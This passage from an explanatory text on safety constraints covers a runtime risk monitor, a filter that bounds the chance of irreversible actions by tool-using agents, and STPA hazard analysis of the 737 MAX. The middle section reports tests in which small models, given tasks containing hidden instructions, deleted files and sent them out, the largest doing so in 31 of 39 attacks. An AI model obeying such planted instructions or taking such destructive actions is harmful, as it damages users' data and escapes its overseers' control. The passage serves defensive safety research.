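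Harm can also continue while its size converges to zero. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitor for AI systems in use that sees only what a system receives and does. From this it estimates how much risk comes from the system's data, hardware and model, and gives each a rating ρ between 0 and 1. Each rating has a budget B, and the monitor can restrict the system to keep its ratings within budget. Banerjee and Raju measure violations by

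V = Σ max(0, ρ − B)²,

summed over the three ratings. They assume that V falls on average by a fraction α at each step, apart from an error of at most ε. In the long run, the average of V is then at most ε/α. With α = 0.2 and ε = 0.002 the bound is 0.01, which would allow one rating to stay 0.1 over budget indefinitely.

If the error varies and its expected values have a finite sum, V converges to zero with probability one. Banerjee and Raju add that this "does not by itself imply that all violations cease after a finite time". A rating that is 1/t over budget at step t, for example, approaches its budget but exceeds it at every step. Whether that matters depends on whether the harm comes from the size of the excess or from exceeding the budget at all.

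These convergence results also concern the ratings, which could differ from the true risks. A separate theorem covers the true risks over a fixed number of steps, provided the monitor estimates the chance of each violation accurately enough. To keep the chance of any violation below 5 per cent over 100 steps and three risks, an even split allows each risk a chance of 0.05/300, or about 0.00017, at each step. This figure has to include the allowance for estimation error. Showing directly that a probability is this low, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 18,000 independent trials without a violation.

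### Limiting the chance of an irreversible act

If an agent deletes a database that has no backup, it doesn't help that its behaviour later converges. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) instead limits the probability that an agent does something irreversible before its task ends.

An engineer first describes the agent's situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is in a protected directory. A filter then lists the actions it permits in each situation. One of them is always to halt and hand over to a person. Let V_k(s) be the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state from situation s within k more actions. It is 1 if the state is already unsafe and 0 once the agent has halted. Otherwise V₀(s) = 0, and for k ≥ 1

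V_k(s) = max over permitted actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V_{k−1}(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to situation s′. If the riskiest permitted action has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing harm each time, for example, then ten actions have a combined chance of 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. The formula takes the worst permitted action at every step, so the bound holds for any AI model behind the filter.

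The filter estimates these probabilities from logs of past use and adds a margin for error. If an action appears too rarely in the logs, the filter uses the worst result that the engineer has listed as possible. In a simulated file system, the logs came from a careful agent that had never gone near a hazard. A simpler filter, which used the observed frequencies without adjustment, certified a risk of zero, yet an adversary caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter stopped the adversary by forbidding only 4.2 per cent of the combinations of situation and action.

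They also tested the filter with a scripted agent and six set-ups of small Qwen models. Some of the models' tasks contained hidden instructions to delete files and send them out. The share of harmful runs ranged from zero to 84.7 per cent without the filter, and none of the 1,050 runs with it caused harm. Without the filter, the largest model followed the malicious instructions in 31 of 39 attacks. The filter blocked these deletions without reducing the share of tasks the model completed. A smaller model's success rate rose from 3.3 to 38.7 per cent, because when the filter blocked a command, the model went back for a confirmation it had skipped.

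The filter works without information about a model's goal, so it can prevent harm from a wrong goal that nobody has noticed. However, someone has to define the harm in advance, and the listed facts must include everything relevant to each action's effects. Baheri and Wei can use logs to test whether the facts are complete, but passing the test doesn't prove that they are. The method also assumes that halting is safe, which is reasonable for an agent that manages files but not for a program landing an aircraft.

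### Starting from the hazards

Many of these constraints work only if somebody has already thought of the hazard. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards systematically, and she and John Thomas describe it in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). STPA treats safety as a control problem, but it derives constraints from hazards instead of from a system's equations.

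Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. The diagram includes people and organisations as well as machines. For every command, the analysts ask whether it would be hazardous to give it, to leave it out, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they look for ways each hazardous case could happen. For example, a controller may work exactly as designed but receive false information.

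In the 737 MAX case, one hazard is that the stabiliser moves so far that the pilots can no longer hold the nose up. MCAS moves the stabiliser by commanding nose-down trim. If it fails to give this command at a high angle of attack, the control column feels too light. If it gives the command at a normal angle, it pushes the nose down unnecessarily, and if it keeps repeating the command after the pilots' corrections, the movements can add up to a dive. The constraints are therefore that MCAS must not push the nose down at a normal angle of attack, and that the total stabiliser movement it commands must stay within what the pilots can counteract.

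Analysts would then ask how MCAS could violate these constraints, which would lead them directly to the single sensor. They would also ask what could prevent the pilots from correcting MCAS, such as a manual that doesn't mention it. Because the diagram would also include the FAA, they would ask how the agency would find out if its assumptions about pilots' reactions were wrong.

A stability test shows only whether the trim loop settles, and the toy model's loop does settle with the Lion Air sensor's constant error. STPA would lead analysts to consider a false reading before they had written any equations, although the right answers are easy to fill in after two crashes. STPA makes analysts ask about each command, but they can still overlook a cause or wrongly dismiss it as too unlikely.

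To explain why a controller might give a hazardous command, analysts also need to know what rule it follows and what information it uses. Engineers could read MCAS's rule in its software, but nobody can yet reliably read the rule a large neural network has learned. For the program in the platform game, STPA could identify running past the coin as a hazard and suggest a test with the coin in a new place, but it could not determine before that test whether the program had learned to reach the coin or to go right.

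STPA also relies on people to decide which losses count. The owner of a pricing program might list lost sales and breaches of competition law but leave out the higher prices that customers pay.
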